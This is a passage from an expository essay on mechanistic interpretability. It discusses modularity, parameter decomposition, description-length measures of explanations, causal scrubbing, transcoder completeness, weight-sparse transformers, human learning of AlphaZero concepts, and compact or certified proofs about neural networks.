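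A cluster of weights also may not have a function of its own. Filan and colleagues trained networks to memorise random labels for random images, and these became about as clustered as networks that learned real tasks. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) likewise warns that modularity in graph theory differs from modularity in engineering. The modularity score can change even when the computation does not, for example if we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten.

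Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules by function. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that kept only the weights needed for one part of the task. In one experiment, a network had to compute a + b and c + d, both modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. Using the same weights for both additions would require fewer weights. With only the weights kept by the mask for the first sum, accuracy was 100% on that sum and 1% on the second. With the mask inverted, so that only the other weights remained, a feedforward network scored 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second, so it had evidently learned addition separately for each sum.

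Another network, trained to add or multiply the same pair of numbers, used partly separate weights for the two operations, especially in its hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues concluded that networks specialise but do not reuse their parts, and that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves than on whether the operations are alike. They suspected that routing different inputs to one shared part is hard for networks to learn.

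This conclusion doesn't hold for every network. Llama uses the same addition neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months. This may be because a language model passes both kinds of question through the same residual stream, so it has less routing to learn.

### Splitting parameters into components

A mask assigns whole weights to a function, but one weight can serve several functions. Consider a matrix with two rows:

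[2 1; 1 2] = 1.5 × [1 1; 1 1] + 0.5 × [1 −1; −1 1]

The matrix turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3) and the input (1, −1) into (1, −1). All four weights contribute to both results, so this is a tiny distributed memory of the kind that Hinton and colleagues described. But the matrix is also the sum of two simple parts, one that produces the whole output for (1, 1) and nothing for (1, −1), and another that does the reverse.

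Parameter decomposition searches for such parts in trained networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training stores mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires the parts to add up to the original parameters and to be as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input.

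*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each part reads one direction and writes to one direction, like the two parts of the small matrix, and there can be more parts than neurons, which allows for superposition. A second network estimates which parts the model needs for each word. Removing any combination of the other parts, wholly or partly, should leave the model's output the same, even when a search selects the most damaging combination. Without this requirement, one could invent a separate part for every training text, and the parts would reproduce the right outputs but amount to a lookup table unrelated to how the model works.

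The method found about 10,000 parts in use, with an average of 205 needed at each position in a text. Allowing eight times as many possible parts hardly changed the number in use, whereas two methods that decompose activations kept splitting their features more finely.

Most parameter components in the attention layers are also spread over several heads. One pair of components makes the model attend to recent words. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced this attention in every head that had shown it strongly, while removing comparable components had no noticeable effect. Researchers would call this behaviour distributed if they used heads as units, but localised if they used parameter components.

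The decomposition is far from exact. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts judged necessary, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about its level after 12% of training. They also ran a worst-case test, searching for damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded parts. A 20-step search changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no change, and a 320-step search changed them by 40.2. They argue that perfect robustness is not the right goal, because a search can exploit faint noise from inactive parts, but they expect much better results are possible.

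These results support a different kind of modularity from Simon's. Bushnaq and colleagues call a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. Parts that are rarely needed may still interact strongly when they are needed, and little research has examined how they interact at the neurons.

### Variables before modules

Olah argues that researchers can manage without modules but not without meaningful variables. A program written as one giant function is hard to read, but one whose memory isn't divided into variables is much harder, because no single instruction makes sense. If researchers find meaningful features, they can understand each parameter separately as a connection between two features, which Olah calls the "ultimate kind of modularity".

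The argument that understanding features comes before finding modules is convincing, since dividing the XOR network into groups would not have explained what its weight of −2 means. But even if we understood every feature, a billion connections between them would still be a billion separate facts. Modules let us leave most of those facts out, as Simon's thermometer shows.

### The complex-systems objection

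Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the whole bottom-up approach is a mistake. They first argue that meteorologists do not trace molecules, and psychologists do not add up the contributions of neurons, because systems with countless weak, nonlinear connections have properties that appear only at a higher level.

Meteorologists can ignore molecules, but only because temperature and pressure summarise what the molecules do. Whether a language model has such summaries is a question about its internal organisation. Hendrycks and Hiscott's preferred alternative, representation engineering, also involves examining a model's internals. Researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them, without explaining how the model computes them.

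Their next premise is that AI models are complex systems of this kind, and that this complexity makes them powerful. As evidence that single components reveal little, they note that models often keep their overall behaviour when whole layers are removed. But backup components could explain this, and a system with backups still has a mechanism. Size doesn't rule out simple structure either, since Huang and colleagues reduced a 16-million-line translation of a model to three lines. Because that model was small and had only one task, the result shows only that irreducibility doesn't follow from size.

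The premise about length is harder to dismiss. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could condense terabytes of weights into a paragraph, and say that if anyone could, a far smaller model would do the same job. They quote Hinton's 2018 remark that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. These points count against a short explanation of everything a model does, but Olah, for one, does not expect one. A rule can also be simple once a network has the right variables. "Windows above wheels" is a simple rule for detecting cars, but only if the network already detects windows and wheels.

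They add that any summary drops edge cases, which include many of the dangers. A top-down summary, such as a direction for honesty, drops them too. Mechanistic accounts have at least sometimes predicted unusual failures. For example, Wang and colleagues used their circuit to find sentences on which GPT-2 picks the wrong name.

Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the field's disappointing results. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. In another DeepMind project, months of work on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla only partly explained how it performs one task. Both results are disappointing, but another of their examples, saliency maps, never described mechanisms. A few months later, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that success stories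 were multiplying fast. The disappointing results are a good reason to fund other approaches as well, but they can't show that models have no mechanisms to find.

### What irreducibly distributed computation would be

A computation would be irreducibly distributed if, whatever units we used to describe it, nearly every unit mattered on every input and the effect of changing one unit depended on the details of nearly all the others. The units must come from a reasonably simple class, such as neurons, directions or parameter components, because almost any algorithm can be made to fit a network if any mapping between the two is allowed.

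A computation can be spread over many neurons or weights and still be decomposable. The three features in two neurons, the small matrix and the attention to recent words are all spread out in one set of units but easy to separate in another. A decomposable computation can also require a long explanation. A table of random answers to every string of 20 bits has about a million entries, and fewer than one such table in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. But each entry works independently of the others, so the table is perfectly decomposable.

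Nobody appears to have shown that a trained network computes anything in this irreducible way. The closest evidence is the part of a model's behaviour that decompositions fail to capture, such as the extra prediction error in Bushnaq and colleagues' model. That error could come from many weak interactions that no small set of parts can replace, from an imperfect search for the parts, or from the method's assumption that mechanisms add up linearly in the parameters, which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) calls an empirical question for realistic networks. If the error does not shrink as search methods improve and researchers try other kinds of parts, the case for irreducibly distributed computation will be much stronger.

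## How short, accurate and complete an explanation can be

Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition made their model's predictions worse, so it left something out, as nearly every explanation of a trained network does. To judge how much this matters, we need a standard for a complete explanation and a way to measure what is missing.

### What a complete account covers

An account of a network is complete if it describes every part that matters, and compositional if we can combine the descriptions to predict what the whole network does. The formulas for A and B in the XOR network, together with output = A − 2B, are complete and compositional. Suppose we replace the formulas with labels: A is 1 when at least one input is 1, and B is 1 when both are. The account is still complete, because every hidden neuron has a description, but it is no longer compositional. On the input (1, 1), the labels give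 1 − 2 = −1, while the real output is 0.

Coverage can be high in one respect and low in another. Take the GPT-2 circuit for sentences about Mary and John:

- Inputs: it covers sentences from a few templates, a tiny share of all text.
- Components: it gives roles to some attention heads and to none of the layers of neurons.
- Behaviour: it accounts for the difference between the scores of two names, and not for the probability of "her" or "the".

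Whether the circuit includes every head the model uses for that task is a narrower question of completeness.

### Explanation as compression

The minimum description length principle weighs the length of an explanation against its accuracy by measuring both in bits. It prefers the explanation E with the smallest total:

total = L(E) + L(D | E)

L(E) is the length of the explanation E. L(D | E) is the length of whatever else we would need to reconstruct the data D exactly. Here, D is the network's behaviour.

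Suppose a network answers yes or no to each of 1,024 possible inputs. A table of the answers takes 1,024 bits. A rule can be much shorter, but we have to add a list of its exceptions, and naming each exception takes 10 bits because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Exceptions | Bits for exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 1,024 |
| Crude rule | 20 | 64 | 640 | 660 |
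| Better rule | 100 | 8 | 80 | 180 |
| Exact rule | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The better rule takes fewer bits in total than the exact rule, even though it is wrong about eight inputs, because the exact rule adds 200 bits and saves only 80. The calculation treats all eight errors alike, so it is a poor way to choose a rule if one of them is dangerous.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a closely related standard. They call an explanation "hard to vary" if no small change to it would increase

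log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. The base-2 logarithm of accuracy, minus complexity in bits, is the negative of the total above. Simplicity has several meanings, which can rank explanations differently. An explanation with one neuron and a page-long formula contains fewer entities than one with five neurons and a line for each, but it takes more bits to write down.

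A short description can still explain nothing. A zip file can store a network's parameters in less space and reproduce them exactly, but it doesn't help anyone understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise this objection and reply that explanations are the kind of compression that helps someone understand. One difference is that we can work out what happens when B doubles directly from the formula A − 2B, whereas with a zip file we have to unpack it and run the network.

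### Every explanation has a precision and a metric

Suppose training had given the XOR network an output weight of −1.97 instead of −2. For the input (1, 1), "subtract twice B" would then predict 0, but the network would output 0.03. The explanation is perfect if we round outputs to 0 or 1, but it is off by 0.03 if we compare the raw outputs. Each halving of that error requires about one more bit to state the weight.

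The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two explanations. For example, a component might output two independent numbers, p with a variance of 9 and q with a variance of 1, while later layers use only q. Replacing the component with an account of p alone would capture 90% of the variance but ruin the network's answers, while an account of q alone would capture only 10% and preserve them all.

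Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similar reversal in real models. They compared two substitutes for a layer of neurons. A transcoder learns to compute the layer's output from a small number of active features. The simpler substitute keeps only the layer's most active neurons and adjusts the result with one trained linear map. In Gemma 3 4B and other models, the simpler substitute preserved the model's predictions better, as measured by KL divergence, but explained less of the variance in the layer's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. However, part of the simpler substitute's advantage may come from the linear map, because the map was trained directly to lower KL divergence.

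### How errors accumulate

Small errors matter more when an explanation has many parts. Suppose an explanation has 20 steps in a row, the description of each step is right on 95% of inputs, and the final prediction is right only if every description is. If the errors are independent, the whole explanation is right on about 36% of inputs (0.95²⁰).

| Accuracy of each step | Accuracy of 20 steps |
|---|---|
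| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

If an explanation describes 20 steps and the descriptions fail independently, each must be right 99.7% of the time for the whole explanation to be right 95% of the time. If each description is right on only 95% of inputs, the whole is right on 95% when they all fail on the same inputs, but it is never right when no two fail on the same input, because 20 × 5% = 100%.

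### Causal scrubbing

Testing each part separately can therefore make an explanation look much better than it is. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to test a whole hypothesis about what information each part of the network carries. If the hypothesis is right, replacing a part's activation with its activation on any other input for which that information is the same should not make the network perform worse. Causal scrubbing makes such replacements at random throughout the network and measures how much worse it performs.

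The labels for the XOR network fail this test because of the label for A. If A carried only whether at least one input is 1, we could run the network on (1, 1) with A set to 1, its value on (0, 1), without changing the output. But the output changes from 0 to −1. The label for B passes because B is 0 on all three inputs that don't contain two 1s.

The result is a single score:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model's loss)

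Loss is the model's prediction error. The baseline destroys the relationship the hypothesis is meant to explain, for example by shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, one of the original tests, used a small model with two layers of attention heads. An induction head continues repeated text. It compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies a value from the positions that match. In the standard account, the query and the value each depend only on the token at their own position, and the key depends only on the token just before its position.

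The model's loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when the induction heads received unrelated text. The table shows how much of this increase each hypothesis recovered, first for its claims about values, keys and queries separately, then for all three together. The product column multiplies the three separate scores.

| Hypothesis | Values | Keys | Queries | Product | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
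| Standard account | 90% | 79% | 51% | 36% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of other first-layer heads | 97% | 86% | 76% | 63% | 62% |
| Also includes the last three positions | 97% | 91% | 87% | 77% | 76% |
| Also leaves some first-layer heads untouched | 97% | 97% | 98% | 92% | 91% |
| Replaces some of those heads with a simple rule | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

In every row, the joint score is close to the product, as it would be if the errors were independent. The highest-scoring hypothesis is vague, because it doesn't specify what an untouched head does. The last hypothesis is more specific but scores five points lower.

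### What "percent of loss recovered" hides

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* warns that the score is not very meaningful as a fraction, since it can be negative or exceed 100%. The score also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on a yes-or-no task, and shuffling its confident answers raises the loss to 4.1. An explanation that ignores the inputs and gives each answer a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.7, so it scores 85%. Averaging can also hide errors. If the model's loss is 1 on each of two inputs and the scrubbed model's losses are 0 and 2, both average 1 and the score is 100%.

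Ryan Greenblatt argued more broadly in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue with Neel Nanda and Buck Shlegeris, that existing explanations accounted for little of what models could do, and that even an explanation that recovered a high percentage of a model's performance might leave out the abilities that matter most. For example, suppose a baseline that uses only word frequencies has a loss of 7.0, an older language model 2.1 and a newer one 2.0. The older model recovers 4.9 of the 5.0 points between the baseline and the newer model, or 98%. An explanation of the newer model with the same score could omit everything that the newer model does better. Greenblatt roughly estimated that a 2% shortfall was about the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so a useful explanation of the whole model might have to recover 99%.

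Greenblatt suggested asking instead how much training compute would produce a model with the same loss as the explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues used a measure of this kind when they compared their decomposition to an earlier stage of the model's training.

Nanda found the argument compelling but doubted that the threshold had to be so high, because the stronger model's advantage may lie in a few crucial places rather than in being slightly better everywhere. If so, a better test would be to measure the explanation on tasks that only the stronger model can do, which the dialogue also discusses. His second reason was that the replacements themselves may damage a model even when the explanation is right. Later research on circuits gives this some support, since the altered context changed how circuits ranked.

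Shlegeris, who had worked on causal scrubbing, wrote a few months after its publication, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Redwood Research later stopped working on interpretability, partly because of these results.

### What current methods leave unexplained

Cross-layer transcoders, which are used to build attribution graphs, are now the best-known substitutes for a network's layers. Each feature can contribute to its own layer and all later ones. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one on Qwen3-8B. It had 32,768 features per layer, with 360 in total active for each token, and left an average of 27% of the variance in the layers' outputs unexplained.

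An attribution graph puts whatever the transcoder misses into error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Over 100 prompts, Zhuo and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.90 and a replacement score of 0.62. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come directly from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node. It is lower because error accumulates along a path, as before. One that keeps 90% at each step has about 66% left after four steps and 59% after five.

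For the smaller models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of 0.8, with 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained. The studies may have used different kinds of prompts, so model size may not explain the gap.

Larger transcoders leave less of the variance unexplained, but the improvement is slow. Zhuo and colleagues found that the unexplained share falls in proportion to m^−0.16, where m is the number of features. If that trend continued, halving the share would take about 76 times as many features. The estimate is uncertain because they varied m only fourfold.

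Even the explained variance may overstate how much we understand, because a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output without computing it in the same way. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how a layer of Gemma 3 4B and its transcoder respond to small changes in their input, and found a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Features that closely track a single neuron accounted for nearly all of that similarity, and the remaining features alone reached about 0.05.

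Researchers may also interpret less than their methods recover. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work on feature circuits in which the circuits researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

### Training networks that are easier to explain

Researchers can get a shorter explanation by changing how they train the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

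"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" examines models trained on Python code and identifies circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. At equal prediction error on the training data, circuits in a weight-sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary one. The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output, which determines the closing mark. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the explanation covers this task but not everything the parts might do.

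Another circuit determines whether a list needs one or two closing brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average. As they predicted, the full model often closed long nested lists with too few brackets, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is a harder test of an explanation than recovering loss on familiar inputs.

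Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the whole model larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

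### Where the trade-off comes from

These results show that accurate explanations are long partly because of the networks themselves, since two networks with equal prediction error can need circuits of very different sizes. Senthil Kumar's retraining experiments support this. Across four tasks and eight models, retraining made circuits 8.1 times smaller on average than those the best published search found in the original models. The same search procedure without retraining gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, so the search alone does not explain the reduction. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may perform some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

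Some of the error in explanations also comes from the methods used to produce them. Zhuo and colleagues compared their transcoder with a standard design that used 452 active features per token, left 32% of the variance unexplained and had a replacement score of 0.59. Their transcoder used fewer features and did better on both measures, so the standard design's errors were not all an unavoidable result of keeping the explanation short.

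Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure an explanation's length relative to what the reader already knows. "Add the two angles and choose the nearest answer" is a short account of modular addition for someone who knows trigonometry. Anyone else has to learn the trigonometry too, which takes far longer than reading one explanation but is worthwhile if the same ideas help to explain many other networks.

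## Explanations for people to understand and explanations for machines to check

A person needs some background to follow an explanation, but a computer can check a proof without understanding it. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written for people, is 129 pages long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents a version that a computer can check, which Claude wrote in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, so reading it at one line per second without a break would take five months.

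Explanations of neural networks can also serve different goals:

- Understanding: a person grasps how the network produces its behaviour.
- Prediction and control: a person can tell what the network will do, or make it do something else.
- Verification: a machine confirms a precise claim about the network.

Researchers can reach any of these goals without the others. For understanding alone, take a network of 50 identical layers, each of which computes

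f(x) = 2x − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

for a number x between 0 and 1. Each layer doubles x and folds any result above 1 back below it, and there is nothing more to understand. But each layer also doubles any error in x, so an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after 20 layers. Someone who can measure and set x only to six decimal places can't predict the final output, or choose an input that produces a particular one.

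A researcher can make a model refuse requests by adding a direction to its activations, without knowing how the model computes a refusal. A computer can also confirm that a small network is always right by running it on every possible input, but this doesn't explain how the network works.

### What a person can follow

A network is simulatable if a person can work through its calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. The XOR network is simulatable, but the 512-neuron network that adds modulo 113 is not. The explanation of the larger network is still simulatable, because a person can add angles by hand. Simulatability is therefore a more useful test of explanations than of networks.

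To test whether people understand an explanation, a researcher can give it to them and ask them to predict the network's outputs on new inputs. But if the network is right 95% of the time, people who ignore the explanation and solve the task correctly will also score 95%. The test therefore needs a comparison group without the explanation, and inputs that the network gets wrong. It also needs questions about interventions, such as what the XOR network outputs on (1, 1) when B is set to 0, because people could answer all the other questions from a table of outputs without understanding the network.

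*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) adds two requirements. First, an explanation should have few enough conditions for people to follow, even though a formal language lets us write "small and round and red and …" without end. Second, the concepts in the explanation should determine the output. If a model classifies something as an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should not change the classification.

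### Are all networks understandable?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the conjecture is that people can understand everything that matters for the behaviour of a system that has learned to generalise. In its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it. To do so, they may need plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as memory aids.

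This principle could fail if a machine uses concepts that people lack. People could learn some of these, but others might be "alien concepts", which matter to the machine's computation but which nobody could ever translate into human terms. The principle implies that few or no important concepts are alien.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for the principle, but compare it to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. This gives the principle little support, because a person with enough paper could simulate a network one multiplication at a time without understanding any of it. The principle is also hard to refute as stated. It applies only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define, and any failure to understand a network might just mean that people need more time.

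They also believe that if even the weak form is false, the field can't explain networks to people. That seems right if the aim is to understand whole models. But someone who wants to know whether a model uses a particular direction when it lies needs to understand only a small part of the model, and a machine can verify some claims that nobody understands.

### Teaching grandmasters

Chess offers a way to test whether people can learn a machine's concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction v in the program's activations, and looked for directions with few non-zero entries for which

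v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations along the line of play that AlphaZero prefers, and z⁻ₜ for those along a worse line. Such a direction tracks something that AlphaZero's plan increases. (Reversing the inequality finds things that the plan avoids.)

Schut and colleagues then filtered the concepts by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checking whether it then chose the full program's moves more often in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could reconstruct them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

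Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. This suggests that experts can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but no control group studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players. We also can't infer from the study how common alien concepts are, because the first filter discards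 concepts that are hard to teach even to another network.

The players' improvement is also closer to prediction than to understanding. In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king's position, which later makes it worth giving up the queen. In another for the same concept, it moves its queen to prepare an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

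### New words, and explanations written by models

In a companion paper, Ayonrinde proposes teaching people machine concepts more generally. Outside chess, this may require new vocabulary. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to a language model by training only the vector for each word on examples of a concept. Putting one of these words in a prompt could then control properties of the model's output such as flattery, incorrectness or length.

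Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model what its new words meant. It described a word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, they put each one into a prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. Some descriptions worked even though they seemed unrelated to the concept to a human reader. They call these "machine-only synonyms".

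A description can therefore be accurate, as measured by its effect on a model, without being informative to a person. This is a problem for automated explanation, in which one model describes another's components and often a third model judges the descriptions. Researchers need some automation because nobody can label millions of features by hand, but its accuracy is uneven. For example, only 63% of Franco and colleagues' signals in GPT-2 received a usable description. Models can also misdescribe themselves, as Claude did when it reported carrying the 1. If the describing and judging models share associations that people lack, they may agree on a description that no person could use. Testing whether people make better predictions after reading a description is a better measure of understanding.

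### Proofs that use a mechanism

An explanation is useful for verification if it makes a proof shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no layers of neurons. On average, they were right on 99.92% of inputs.

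The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so in the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention. It gets more when the other numbers are smaller.

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove statements of the form "this network's accuracy is at least b". Each proof combines a calculation with an argument that, for any network of this design, the calculation never gives a number above the network's true accuracy. A computer then runs the calculation on one network's parameters. Because this calculation makes up nearly all of the proof, they measured the proof's length in arithmetic operations.

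The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To certify the list 20, 50, 3, 41, it checks lists such as 20, 50, 20, 41 and 3, 50, 3, 41. This works because the head takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 20 and 3 can't affect the result more adversely than the worse of the two alone. Even shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number.

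| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also uses how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without combining related terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they handle worst cases. Suppose one part of a network adds y to the right answer's lead and another adds 1 − y, where y is 0 or 1, so the lead is always 1. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gets 0 from both and cannot guarantee any lead. Someone who knows that both parts depend on the same y can add them first and guarantee the full lead of 1.

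More accurate explanations also gave better guarantees. Some proofs treat the head's attention as a single pattern that depends only on the size of each number. These proofs gave stronger guarantees for networks where this was closer to the truth, even though the proofs were equally long. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend using compact proofs to judge mechanistic explanations from any source, because such proofs favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

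The main obstacle is small errors with no known structure. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is a simple pattern plus a small remainder. In the real network, the remainders mostly don't build up. But a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of remainders unless that can be ruled out, and this made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. In another part of the network, a cruder bound on the remainder cut the guaranteed accuracy from 63% to 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could understand of why such errors don't build up. If so, even a good account of a large model's mechanism may not lead to a useful proof. Nobody yet knows how to scale the method to such models.

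### Certified circuits

Researchers can also prove that a circuit matches the network it came from. Hadad and colleagues give two such guarantees. Under the first, the circuit's outputs stay within a chosen distance δ of the network's for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph. Under the second, the circuit stays within δ on given inputs when the rest of the network supplies any values that some input in a chosen region could produce.

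To check the first guarantee, they combine the network and a copy reduced to the circuit into one network that gives both the same input. A program called a verifier then determines whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. A search removes one component at a time and keeps each removal only if the guarantee still holds.

Hadad and colleagues tested this on small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), objects (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images (TaxiNet). The table compares certified circuits with circuits that the same search found using only sampled inputs.

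| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Adding only a few components turned an unreliable match into a proven one. But the guarantee covers only outputs for inputs near particular images, and it doesn't explain what each component does. It also depends on verifiers that can't yet handle the largest models. Certification took minutes, while sampling took less than a second.

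### Estimates instead of guarantees

Gross and colleagues suggest that heuristic arguments might avoid the problem of small errors. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded their project, takes this approach. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors, each of +0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case they add up to 100 in magnitude, and a proof has to allow for that unless it uses more information about the errors. If the signs are unrelated, the total is usually around 1 in magnitude.

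In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu propose to start from that second assumption. Without specific information about how two quantities X and Y are related, one estimates the average of their product as

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

and revises the estimate when someone points out a connection. In the XOR network, A averages 1 over the four inputs and B averages ¼, so the first estimate for A × B is ¼. Someone then notices that B is 1 only when A is 2, which raises the estimate to the correct value of ½.

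An estimate like this can be wrong because an unnoticed connection may matter a great deal. Someone could also raise or lower it by pointing out only some of the connections. Christiano and his co-authors left open whether any general method can accept good arguments of this kind and reject misleading ones. The difference between an estimate and a proof may be crucial for a rare but disastrous behaviour.

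### What would a language model have to satisfy?

Ordinary software can be verified extensively when there is a clear claim to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes, and proved that the programs in these tests do not crash on any input within set limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs are limited to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

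The specification "does not crash" suits almost any program, but others are narrower. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the format's published standard. In both cases, the proof is only as good as the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing specifications has become the bottleneck now that AI can do much of the proving.

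For language models, this bottleneck is much worse. A model can run without crashing and still give terrible advice. Gross and colleagues' method works for any formally defined measure of performance, and some narrow tasks have such a measure, such as adding two numbers below 100. Hadad and colleagues avoid the problem by using the original network as the specification for the circuit, but matching the original can't show that the original behaves well. One could also prove that a model never outputs a forbidden sentence, but it might still output a paraphrase.

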